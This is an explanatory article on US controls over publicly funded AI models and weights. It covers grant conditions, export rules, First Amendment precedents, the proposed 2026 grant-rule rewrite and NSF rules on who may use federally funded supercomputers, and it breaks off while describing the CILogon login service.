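# Access restrictions and technology-control conditions on publicly funded AI models and weights

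## Model weights, public money and the two kinds of control

Access restrictions and technology-control conditions on publicly funded AI are limits a government sets on who may work on the models it helps pay for and where those models may go afterwards. Governments provide support through grants and contracts, time on supercomputers they own, and data that few others hold, such as medical and genetic records. Some attach conditions, such as requiring participants to come from certain countries or the finished model to stay with the team that built it. The other main tool is export control, under which anyone, publicly funded or not, may need a government licence to send certain goods, software or technology abroad. Governments developed both tools for machines, blueprints and laboratory know-how, but the valuable part of an AI model is a computer file.

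### Weights as files

An AI model that writes text or predicts the shapes of proteins consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A training program sets these numbers by showing the model many examples and repeatedly adjusting the numbers slightly to improve its predictions. For the largest models, this takes thousands of specialised chips and weeks or months. Running a finished model takes much less computing power. The software is often free, and a small model works on a good home computer. Anyone who has the weights can also change the model by briefly continuing the training on examples of their own choice, which is called fine-tuning.

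A model's file size is the number of weights multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly use two bytes per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in about 19 minutes. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and would take about four and a half hours to transfer. Rounding each weight to half a byte cuts these figures to a quarter, usually with a modest loss of quality.

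Nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied. A copy does everything the original does and can run on a machine with no internet connection, so the developer cannot shut it down. Copying also leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed. A developer can ask holders to delete the file, but has to know who they are and trust that they have done it. Searching for stray copies helps only a little, because a few hours of fine-tuning change the numbers, and with them any digital fingerprint of the file, while most of the model's abilities remain.

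Developers make the important choice at release, because they cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, and existing copies stay in use even if the developer withdraws the download. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps the weights and customers send requests to the model, so the developer can refuse a request or close an account. The developer can also release the weights at any time.

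### What a funder supplies, and where it can set terms

A public funder's control over a project depends on whether it provides money, computing time or data. Once it has paid out money, it depends largely on the recipient's reports. The operator of a public supercomputer can check every user before granting access and shut an account halfway through a project, but it has no such control over weights that a user has already copied elsewhere. A funder that hands over a copy of its data has no more control over that copy than a developer has over published weights, whereas one that keeps the data in its own secure system can inspect whatever researchers take out. Researchers may take out a model, and models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, so a funder with confidential records has reason to care about the weights as well.

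A funder can set terms on who takes part, how the team does the work and where the results go. Terms on participation limit eligibility, typically by excluding organisations from a country of concern, meaning a state that a law or an award names as a security risk, such as China or Russia. The list differs from one law or award to the next. Terms on the work cover matters such as computer security, record-keeping or the software the team may use. Terms on results restrict onward transfer, which means passing the funded technology to someone outside the award by sale, licence, sharing or publication. Officials can settle most eligibility questions before the funder pays out any money, but a limit on the onward transfer of weights has to hold for as long as anyone wants the file.

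### Funding conditions

A funding condition binds a recipient because the recipient agreed to it in return for support. A company that never applied has no obligation to the funder, even if the model ends up on its servers. Agencies extend these conditions with flow-down clauses, which require a recipient to impose the same terms on its subcontractors and partners, but the terms do not bind anyone who has not signed an agreement.

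The penalties mostly stay within the funding relationship too. Under the general rules for US federal grants, an agency can withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, end the award, or start proceedings to exclude the recipient from later ones. It can also demand money back (clawback). A university that depends on federal grants has strong reason to fear exclusion, but a company whose model is worth many times the grant may consider repayment a reasonable price for freedom from the grant's conditions.

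According to Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, US agencies rarely use their power to recover money and can rarely add terms once an award has begun. A NOFO, or notice of funding opportunity, is the document in which an agency announces a grant, its restrictions and how it will judge applicants. Bateyko and Levy describe security cameras that the Department of Housing and Urban Development paid for to reduce crime in public housing. Some housing officials used the cameras to watch tenants, in some places with facial recognition, and to collect evidence for evictions. When members of Congress asked the department to step in, it answered that the officials had broken no rules because the grant did not forbid such uses. The department responded by banning automated surveillance in future grants.

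Bateyko and Levy studied how often agencies plan ahead for AI. They collected 40,514 complete notices that civilian US agencies had posted between 2009 and 2024 on Grants.gov, the government's clearing house for grants. They searched these for 13 terms from White House guidance, including "model weight", then read the 633 matches by hand and found that 407 concerned AI. Of those, 124 offered funding for research, 108 for education and training, and 60 for an AI tool as a main product, while six promoted business partnerships. The remaining 109 suggested AI as a means to some other goal.

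Only nine of the 407, about 2 per cent, set criteria or conditions specific to AI. Some require disclosure. A 2024 notice from the Department of Energy, for example, had applicants describe their AI methods and the staff responsible for them. Others discourage or forbid AI. The Library of Congress barred recipients from producing teaching materials with generative AI, and the Environmental Protection Agency refused to fund "black box concepts" such as machine learning in a programme on water pollution. None of the conditions that Bateyko and Levy describe limits the distribution of a finished model. The closest is a requirement in a 2018 notice from the National Institute of Justice that teams building tools against human trafficking hand over their prototypes at the end for outside auditing.

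The sample lacks notices from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health, two of the main US funders of research, probably because both run their own sites. Bateyko and Levy also deliberately excluded defence and intelligence agencies. They ignored general terms unless the agency tied them to AI, so their count would miss a blanket ban on foreign partners. The finding is good evidence about ordinary civilian grantmaking but weak evidence about the agencies most likely to worry about foreign access.

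No government-wide policy fills this gap. In 2024 the White House budget office wrote risk rules for agencies' own use of AI, and in 2025 it replaced them, but neither version applies to grants. Bateyko and Levy suspect that the 2024 omission was deliberate, because advocacy groups had asked the office to include grants. The administration that wrote the 2024 rules did attach risk controls to grant money in biosecurity, in its policy on screening synthetic DNA and RNA.

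### Export controls

Export controls bind people whether or not they have agreed to them. The main US controls are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover, with some exclusions, every item in the United States, every item of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with US technology. They apply regardless of who paid for the item. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, wilful violations are crimes punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

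An item can fall under the regulations and still need no licence. Whether it needs one depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a list of the more sensitive goods and technologies, to which it added some model weights in January 2025 under a rule that it formally rescinded in November 2026. Sending a file abroad can count as an export, because the definition includes any transmission out of the country "in any manner". There is an exception for encrypted storage, which lets a US laboratory keep unclassified technology on a foreign server if it encrypts the file end to end, to a federal standard or an equally good one, and does not deliberately store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Giving someone the key, knowing that it will let them open the file, requires the same permission as giving them the file.

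Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, any foreign organisation or anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident or protected refugee. Technology can be released through a conversation, or by letting someone look at equipment that reveals how it works. *Deemed Export*, a guide from the New Mexico Consortium, a non-profit research organisation, gives the example of infrared cameras: sharing the technology with a Chinese national in the United States may fall under the same rules as sending it to China.

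According to BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, an organisation needs a deemed export licence only if it intends to transfer controlled technology to a foreign national and would need a licence to send the same technology to that person's home country. Home country means the latest citizenship or permanent residence, so BIS treats an Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain like a British citizen. These rules don't restrict hiring. A laboratory may employ anyone with the right papers, and needs any required licence only before it shows that person the controlled technology.

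Sometimes the recipient's employer matters more than the technology. A restricted-party list names organisations with which a government limits or bans dealings; the best-known American one is the Entity List. BIS gives the example of an Indian national who used to work for a listed organisation and now wants a job at a US firm. The ordinary rules apply to that person. In a second example, an Indian national on sabbatical from a listed organisation wants to join a training programme in which the firm will discuss technology that normally needs no licence for India. The firm needs a licence in this case because the visitor still works for the listed organisation, and BIS counts anything the visitor learns as a transfer to that organisation.

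Unclassified technology or software is outside the export regulations when the public can obtain it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from open libraries or public websites. This published-information exclusion appears in *§ 734.7 Published* of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. A laboratory may need a licence to email a controlled design to one colleague abroad, but if it posts the design on a public website, the regulations no longer cover that design. Read literally, the exclusion also covers model weights that anyone may download and pass on. It is less clear whether it covers weights whose licence forbids sharing.

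The exclusion has two exceptions, for some encryption software and for files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use directly to make a gun. Regulators control the gun files even when they are freely posted, because they work as soon as someone loads them into a machine. Model weights work in much the same way, but it is unclear how much a similar rule for weights would do about copies already abroad.

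Fundamental research has its own exclusion, under a policy that dates from the Cold War. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* defines such research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided the researchers have not accepted restrictions on the results for proprietary or national security reasons. In BIS's example, teaching a foreign colleague to grow a pathogen needs no deemed-export licence if the method is already public and the team is going to publish. BIS contrasts this with a sensitive biodefence project that involves proprietary technology and compulsory review before publication.

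A funding condition can therefore subject a laboratory to export law that did not previously apply to it. At Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, scientists lose the exclusion once they present data that a sponsor's contract or funding terms restrict, according to the lab's *Do I need a license to allow foreign national access*. A funder that adds a publication limit to an AI grant may unintentionally remove the exclusion too. If the technology is on the control list, the team may then need a licence before a foreign doctoral student can work with it. However, breaking a grant term is not in itself an export offence. In an answer printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which it has since removed from the regulations, BIS told researchers that breaking controls they had accepted in a grant could bring sanctions "under other laws".

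Remote access, which means using a computer or model in another country without any goods or files being shipped, fits this scheme badly. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity was not an export because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology, according to the law firm WilmerHale's briefing *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It therefore appeared that Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips could rent time on them in South-East Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of these chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

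BIS changed course with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other places under US arms embargo, more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. The rule can also cover chips already installed abroad if the data centre later starts to serve such customers (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

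It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. WilmerHale points out that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed a new statute. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

### Questions to ask of any condition

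A funder's condition may not bind someone who receives a model third-hand, because that person may have signed nothing and may live outside the jurisdiction of the funder's courts.

A control may apply to a login, a dataset, the weights, an engineer's knowledge or the computing power needed to run a model. A strict rule on weights does little to restrict a customer who can use the same model from abroad.

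A grant term may end with the award or continue for years afterward, depending on how it is drafted, while export control usually ends on the day of publication.

Grant officers look for breaches by reading reports and making site visits, though Bateyko and Levy note that the officers look for fraud more than they review performance. Export investigations are slow. In 2026 the US senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner proposed doubling the time limit for export-control cases from five years to ten, because Chinese smuggling operations often take more than five years to uncover and prosecute, according to The Siasat Daily's *US senators target China tech loopholes*. Smuggled chips leave invoices and customs forms, but the only trace of a copied weights file may be a line in a server log, which goes unnoticed unless someone reads the log.

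## Precedents on restricting publicly funded research

A US agency has two established ways to limit research it funds. It can classify the work, or it can define the funded project narrowly and pay for nothing else. Agencies run into problems when they leave research unclassified but try to control what the researchers publish, or when they use a grant to govern what the recipient does outside the funded project. The law comes from disputes over microchips, heart pumps, family-planning clinics and bird flu. No court appears to have ruled on a grant term about model weights.

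### The VHSIC dispute

In 1980 the Pentagon began its Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme, which spent roughly a billion dollars over the decade on faster chips for weapons. Defence contractors did most of the work. The universities' research was unclassified, but the programme's managers held that export rules covered much of it and let universities know they preferred teams of US citizens and permanent residents.

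In February 1981 the presidents of Stanford, Caltech, MIT, Cornell and the University of California wrote to the secretaries of state, defence and commerce to object. They warned that the rules, taken literally, would stop professors from lecturing on chip design with foreign students in the room, hiring foreigners in their laboratories and publishing their findings. Foreign students made up a large share of US engineering doctoral students, so a department could not close one project to foreigners without excluding many of its own people.

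US officials had reason to worry about a large Soviet effort to acquire Western technology, and they put pressure on scientific meetings. Before a 1980 conference on bubble memory, a type of magnetic data storage, the Commerce Department told the organisers that they might need export licences, and the organisers withdrew their invitations to Soviet-bloc scientists. Chinese visitors had to promise not to pass on what they learned. In August 1982 the Pentagon intervened days before an optics conference in San Diego, and authors withdrew around a hundred unclassified papers. Many of these authors had worked on military contracts that already required review before publication, and they had either not sought the review or sought it late.

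### The Corson report and NSDD-189

The National Academy of Sciences set up a panel on the matter, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. Its members included former defence officials, and they received classified briefings on Soviet acquisitions. In *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel accepted that the Soviet Union had gained a great deal of American technology, but found that very little of it had come through universities or open scientific exchange. More had come through espionage, illegal sales and legal trade in equipment. The panel also argued that the United States kept its lead mainly by moving faster than its rivals, and that secrecy would slow its own researchers.

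The panel recommended classification where secrecy was essential and openness nearly everywhere else. For a small grey area in between, it proposed limited controls on unclassified work, and only if a technology met all four of these criteria:

- The technology is developing rapidly, and the step from basic science to application is short.
- It has identifiable direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
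- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

Some AI models would plausibly meet the first three criteria. The fourth is much harder to meet because it rules out controls on any model for which an unfriendly country offers a comparable substitute.

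Even in the grey area, the panel wanted only light restrictions, which both sides would write into the contract at the start. The government could keep nationals of designated countries off a project. Researchers would send a paper to the contract officer and a journal at the same time, and the officer would have 60 days to ask for changes. The university would make the final decision on whether to publish. If the government still objected, it would have to classify the work.

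The Pentagon considered a middle category of controls for unclassified university research but had largely given up the idea by 1984. In September 1985, President Reagan settled the policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). Under the directive, fundamental research, defined much as in today's export rules, is to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control of federally funded fundamental research, the agency must use classification and decide whether to classify before making the award. Agencies may not otherwise restrict the conduct or reporting of unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it.

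Universities could tolerate classification because they could anticipate it. A university that does not want secret work on campus can decline the award or move the project to a separate laboratory. Classification also gives officials a working system of security clearances, marked documents and criminal penalties. Officials must justify the secrecy under an executive order, which lets them classify only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The current order, from 2009, forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security.

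The directive has survived, but compliance has been uneven. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that it remained in force. A few years later, two associations of research universities surveyed 20 campuses and found well over a hundred proposed awards that restricted publication or foreign staff, mostly for unclassified work. A president can replace the directive at any time, and a university that receives a clause the directive forbids probably cannot sue to enforce the directive. It would have to base its lawsuit on a statute or the Constitution.

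### Funding conditions in court

The Supreme Court has had to decide how far the First Amendment protects the speech of people who take government money. *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) concerned Title X, a federal programme that funds family-planning clinics. The health department had barred staff in funded projects from counselling patients about abortion or referring them for one, and had required clinics to keep any abortion work physically and financially separate. The Court upheld the rules five to four. Chief Justice William Rehnquist reasoned that the government may fund one activity and not another, and that a clinic remained free to do as it liked in a separate programme with other money.

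Rehnquist cautioned that universities are a traditional sphere of free expression, which limits the government's power to control speech there through conditions on its subsidies. This caution was not part of the holding, but a trial court relied on it within months.

*Stanford v. Sullivan* (1991) is the closest precedent for a limit on publishing research results. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had chosen Stanford for a five-year contract worth about $1.5 million to study a device that helps a failing heart pump blood. One clause required the researchers to give notice before they published preliminary findings. It also let an official block findings that might mislead the public and endanger health or harm the agency. Stanford refused the clause, and NIH gave the contract to another university.

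Judge Harold Greene ruled for Stanford. He observed that the clinic staff in *Rust* could speak freely outside the project, while the Stanford clause barred researchers from discussing their own preliminary results anywhere, including at conferences, in lectures and on their own time. He also found the standards for blocking publication too vague and cited Rehnquist's remark about universities. The ruling is limited as a precedent because other courts need not follow a single trial judge, and a court might give more weight to national security than to public health, the government's reason for the clause.

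The Supreme Court distinguished more sharply between conditions that define a funded programme and conditions that control speech outside it in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had required organisations that took federal money to fight AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups objected, partly because the policy could alienate the people they were trying to help. The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to two. It reasoned that an organisation cannot hold a belief when spending federal money and drop it when spending its own, so the condition affected all of the organisation's speech. Chief Justice John Roberts conceded that the line between the two kinds of condition "is hardly clear", because the government can always define a programme broadly enough to include the disputed condition. In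 2020, in the same dispute, the Court held that the groups' legally separate foreign affiliates had no First Amendment rights to assert. The same would probably be true of a foreign partner working abroad on a US grant.

The resulting test separates terms that define what the government is paying for from terms that use the money to control speech outside the funded programme. Courts generally allow the former and strike down the latter. The government's position is stronger if the recipient can realistically say or do the forbidden thing separately, with other money. The White House Office of Management and Budget relies on this distinction in its *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), a proposed rewrite of US grant rules. The proposal leans rather heavily on the 2013 case, citing it in a footnote to support the claim that a party who dislikes a grant's limits should decline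 the money. The Court did state that as the general rule, but it ruled against the government.

### Source code and weights

All of this assumes that the recipient wants to publish something the First Amendment protects. For software, the main cases arose from export control. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department treated encryption software as a munition and told him he needed a licence. He sued, arguing that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. A federal trial judge agreed in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the ruling in 1999 by two votes to one, but stressed that much software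 is not expressive. The full court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened its encryption rules soon afterwards, and the rehearing never took place.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed chapter containing the code but would need a licence to export the same code electronically. He sued and lost in the lower court. In 2000 a federal appeals court in Cincinnati reversed, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that the government may still regulate what code does if it meets a less demanding test. That ruling, unlike the one in Bernstein's favour, still stands.

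Weights are more functional than source code. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment likely protects model algorithms but not weights. They note that courts since Bernstein's case have considered how functional software is. They also read the 1999 opinion in that case as denying protection to object code, the machine instructions into which a computer translates source code, because it is directed at a machine rather than a person. Weights resemble object code in this respect, since a training program produces them and nobody learns a model's ideas by reading billions of numbers.

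There is also a respectable argument that the First Amendment protects model weights. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a dispute over the sale of pharmacy records, the Supreme Court treated creating and disseminating information as speech, even though the information was prescription data. Researchers also study weights to learn how models work and publish them so that others can check their results. A court that saw weights as scientific data might protect them more than one that saw them as a machine part. The question is open, and Mark and Scher present their answer only as the likely one.

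Mark and Scher argue that if the government classified AI research done by private scientists, courts would see a classic prior restraint, which is lawful only if publication poses a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. They think a licensing system for releasing models would be more likely to survive a legal challenge, since courts tolerate administrative approval schemes with proper procedures, although Congress would have to authorise one. Mark and Scher favour both kinds of restriction, so their doubts about classifying research carry some weight.

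The US government came closest to meeting the strict standard in 1979, when a judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used unclassified sources, but the Atomic Energy Act treats nuclear-weapon designs as secret from the moment anyone conceives them. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information.

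### The H5N1 papers

A later case involved a funder's influence over results that already existed. In 2011 Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread between ferrets through the air. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. NIH had paid for both projects. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

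In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that Science and Nature publish the conclusions of two H5N1 bird flu studies funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), but omit the details that would let others repeat the work. Health officials passed the request on to the authors and editors. The request was not binding because the work was unclassified and the grants gave NIH no right to block publication. The authors and editors agreed to consider it if the government found a way to give the full details to scientists who needed them.

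Nobody found a way to share the withheld details only with people who qualified to see them. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and then keep the recipients from passing the details on. Export controls exempt published research but not details cut from a paper, so sending them to a laboratory abroad could also require a licence. By then many people had seen the manuscripts, and Fouchier had described the work at a conference in Malta. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting, made up mostly of flu specialists, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

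The advisory board looked at revised versions in March 2012. It backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, and the health department accepted the advice.

Meanwhile, the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his revised manuscript to *Science* in Washington, because European Union rules on goods with both civilian and military uses covered know-how about dangerous viruses. Fouchier at first said he would send it without one, but in April 2012 he applied under protest and received the licence within days. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

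Erasmus then went to court to establish that it had never needed a licence. The EU rules exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. In 2013 a Dutch district court sided with the government, reasoning that Fouchier had gone beyond basic research because he had a practical aim, and that combining published methods in a new way produced something not yet public. An appeals court set the judgment aside in 2015 on the procedural ground that Erasmus had received its licence and had nothing left to gain from the case, which left the scope of the exemption unsettled.

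NIH had funded the research but could only make requests about the manuscript, while the Dutch government had the legal power to block it and chose not to. NIH had more power over future experiments. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, and researchers who depended on that money had to stop.

### A grant clause against publishing weights

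Suppose an agency pays a team to train a model and writes into the grant: "The recipient shall not publish the weights of any model trained under this award."

The agency would argue that the clause defines the project it is funding, a model with restricted access, just as Title X funded family planning without abortion counselling. It would point out that the team can still write papers about its methods and results, and can train a different model with other money and publish that one. The agency might also argue that the weights are not speech, which would end the First Amendment argument if a court agreed. It could cite *Snepp v. United States* (1980), in which the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement that a CIA officer had signed voluntarily.

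The university team would reply that the clause resembles the one in *Stanford* because it never expires, covers the researchers' own results, and applies even when they are no longer working on the grant. The freedom to train another model means little if the training run cost more than the university could raise elsewhere. Other scientists often need the weights to check a paper's claims, so withholding them weakens the paper too. The team could also cite NSDD-189. If the model counts as fundamental research and no statute authorises the limit, the agency's own policy is to either classify the weights or leave them unrestricted.

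A court would probably uphold the clause if the recipient were a company building a product. A university would have a better chance of defeating it, especially if the agency gave vague reasons or also kept a veto over papers. A clause covering "any model the recipient develops" during the award would reach work the agency had not paid for, and it would fail under the 2013 decision if weights are speech. A clause with an end date and a named official who must give reasons would be easier to defend than a permanent ban.

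An agency that wants to keep the weights could avoid much of this by buying the model under a procurement contract. The contract can include a standard "special works" clause, which bars the contractor from publishing anything it first produces under the contract without written permission. Grants usually let the recipient hold the copyright in what it makes, while the government keeps a licence to use and publish it.

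Even a valid clause would leave much uncovered. The paper explaining how to train the model is the part of a project that the law most strongly protects from restriction, and it is also what a rival with plenty of chips most needs. Withholding the weights mainly hinders people who could run or adapt a model but could not afford to train one.

### The 2026 rewrite of US grant rules

On 29 May 2026, the Office of Management and Budget and about 40 grant-making agencies proposed a rewrite of the guidance on federal grants. Each agency currently adopts the guidance for itself, but the new version would be a binding regulation across the government. It includes the widest limits on foreign participation yet proposed for federal grants.

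Agencies could make research and development awards only to organisations formed under US law, unless a statute allowed otherwise or a senior political appointee found a compelling interest. A foreign organisation could still take part as a subcontractor or under a US recipient's award. Agencies would have to apply a "domestic-first framework" and include work abroad only if justified and in the national interest. They would consider, for instance, whether the work gave access to expertise, facilities or data that the United States lacked.

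A separate section would prohibit recipients from spending federal money on any collaboration with a "covered" foreign country or entity. It is modeled on the Wolf Amendment, a 2011 law renewed in later spending acts, which stops NASA and the White House science office from using their funds to work bilaterally with China. Under the proposed section, an agency head could make an exception for an activity that posed no risk to national security and served the national interest. In line with the court cases, the ban would cover only federal money, and the budget office states that recipients may still pay for such collaborations from other sources.

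The rule defines a covered country broadly, as one that US law designates as a foreign adversary, as a "country of particular concern", or as subject to security-related sanctions or restrictions. The State Department uses "country of particular concern" for severe violators of religious freedom, which have included Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Read literally, the rule would bar a federally funded AI project with a Saudi state university because of the country's record on religious freedom.

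The Federation of American Scientists, a research-policy group, argued in *FAS Comment RE*, its submission to the budget office, that a ban would move the risk to other countries, where partners would continue the work without American terms. It expected universities to drop lawful projects out of caution, as some have under the much narrower Wolf Amendment. It preferred to strengthen existing rules that require researchers to disclose their foreign ties. If the government insisted on screening partners, the group wanted a fixed ownership threshold of 25 per cent, a decision within 45 days and a right of appeal. The proposal does define "covered foreign entity", a term the group called undefined, as including an entity that a covered country owns or controls, but it does not state how large a stake counts as control.

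Other parts of the proposal could affect publication without forbidding it. According to the Federation, recipients could no longer charge publishing costs to a grant unless Congress or the agency had approved them in advance. An agency could also end an award that no longer served its priorities or the national interest "as they exist at the time of the termination". A team planning to release its weights would have to consider that an official might cancel the rest of its funding, even if the award did not prohibit the release.

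The budget office aimed for the rules to take effect on 1 October 2026. In July, Senate Democrats asked it to withdraw them, arguing that it lacked the legal authority (National Law Review, *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*, 2026). The proposal drew almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue (Roll Call, *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules*, 2026).

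Congress then added a provision to a stopgap spending law barring the budget office from finalising the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026 (Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance*, 2026). The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to six and the House by 370 to 48, and President Trump signed it on 2 September (Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). Opposition to the rule centred on political control of grants and the power to cancel them, so the votes are weak evidence of Congress's views on the limits on foreign partners.

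The budget office has kept working on the rule, and in November it consulted Native American tribes ahead of any final action (Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026)). It has also asked Congress for another stopgap until 31 March 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026). The rule was still a proposal in early December 2026. Campaigners against it warned in *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science* that none of the pending funding bills would renew the block.

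## Who may use federally funded supercomputers in the United States

The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives out computing time as well as money, so it can screen users and close their accounts. In 2026 a congressional committee argued that NSF had neglected to do this and had let Chinese military universities use its supercomputers. The evidence did not fully support the accusation, but NSF did find accounts that broke its rules.

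### How researchers get computing time

The main route to federally funded supercomputers is ACCESS (Advanced Cyberinfrastructure Coordination Ecosystem: Services & Support), which NSF funds with a five-year award of $52 million. Universities and national centres run the machines, ACCESS handles the applications, and researchers pay nothing.

Under ACCESS's allocation policies, a project leader must be a US-based researcher or teacher, at graduate-student level or higher, who works or studies at a US organisation. The leader does not need an NSF or other grant. Successful applicants receive credits, which they exchange for time on a machine, though the machine's operator can refuse the exchange. The smallest projects need only an abstract, medium-sized ones need a proposal of up to five pages, and a panel reviews applications for the largest twice a year. For all but the largest, ACCESS holds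 back half of the credits until the leader files a progress report. Leaders must be prepared to publish their work, and ACCESS does not support confidential or proprietary projects.

A project leader can add collaborators, including colleagues abroad, and each gets an account. A researcher in another country can therefore use an American supercomputer without visiting the United States, provided an eligible American leads the project. ACCESS requires the leader to have a substantive role, not merely act as a proxy for a foreign researcher, and makes the leader responsible for checking that everyone on the project is eligible.

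The second route is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which NSF launched as a pilot in January 2024. It pools computing time, AI models and data from federal agencies and from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot's call for proposals (Argonne Leadership Computing Facility, *NAIRR Program*) invited US-based researchers and educators working for US institutions, including start-ups and small businesses with federal grants. Applicants had to use an institutional email address. Projects ran for 12 months. Individual resources could have their own eligibility rules, so a researcher might qualify for a university cluster but not for a company's cloud service.

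### The 2025 rules on affiliation and restricted parties

ACCESS tightened its rules in the autumn of 2025, in response to a research-security notice that NSF had issued in July. On 24 September, ACCESS's *Important update* (2025) announced that leaders and users would need an institutional email address matching the organisation they listed. Retired, self-employed and otherwise unaffiliated researchers lost their eligibility. A week later, ACCESS (2025) added that no user could be associated with anything on five government lists:

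- countries that the State Department designates as state sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea;
- the Commerce Department's Entity List;
- the companies covered by Executive Order 14032 of 2021, which restricts American investment in Chinese defence and surveillance firms;
- the Pentagon's "1260H" list of Chinese military companies that operate in the United States;
- the Pentagon's "1286" list, which names foreign universities and institutes that it considers a risk to US research.

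Apart from the terrorism list, these rules depend more on a person's employer or institution than on nationality. A Chinese citizen with a post at an American university can lead a project. A researcher at an unlisted Chinese university can join one, unless the machine's operator has stricter rules, but an American who works for a listed university cannot. The phrase "associated with" clearly covers current staff, but it is less clear whether it covers a listed university's former students or people with unpaid visiting titles there.

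ACCESS enforces the two sets of rules differently. It closes the accounts of users with restricted associations. Projects with unaffiliated users keep the time they already have, but ACCESS refuses their requests for more time, extensions or transfers. One user whose email doesn't match the listed organisation is enough to block every request from a project, so leaders have a good reason to keep their user lists accurate. The email rule helps to establish where somebody works, but a person with a genuine address at a restricted university passes it, so someone still has to check the university against the restriction lists.

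### The January letter and the login page

On 15 January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote to NSF's interim director, Brian Stone, that Chinese institutions on US restricted lists had "obtained approved access and login credentials" through ACCESS. He named the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military; the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry; and the University of Science and Technology of China, which a state defence-industry agency helps to run.

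Moolenaar pointed out that one of the available clusters, ACES at Texas A&M University, contains Nvidia H100 chips, which a US company cannot sell to China without a licence. A user in China could train models on them remotely without obtaining the chips or a licence. Moolenaar asked NSF to cut off every listed institution immediately and to provide records by 6 February showing which Chinese entities held credentials and which had been approved for computing time. He also asked whether any had received time while American applicants were waiting.

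His evidence was a screenshot of the ACCESS login page showing the Chinese institutions in a menu. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmaker worries NSF program loophole enables Chinese institutions to access US-backed computing* reported that its staff had typed "China" into the same page and seen dozens of Chinese institutions. This confirms the screenshot but adds no evidence about what the institutions had done.

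The menu comes from CILogon, a service that lets researchers sign in to scientific websites with their university username and password. A user picks a university and is sent to its login page. The university checks the password and sends CILogon identifying details, typically a name, an email address and an identification number, which CILogon passes to the website. Neither CILogon nor the website needs to store a password.

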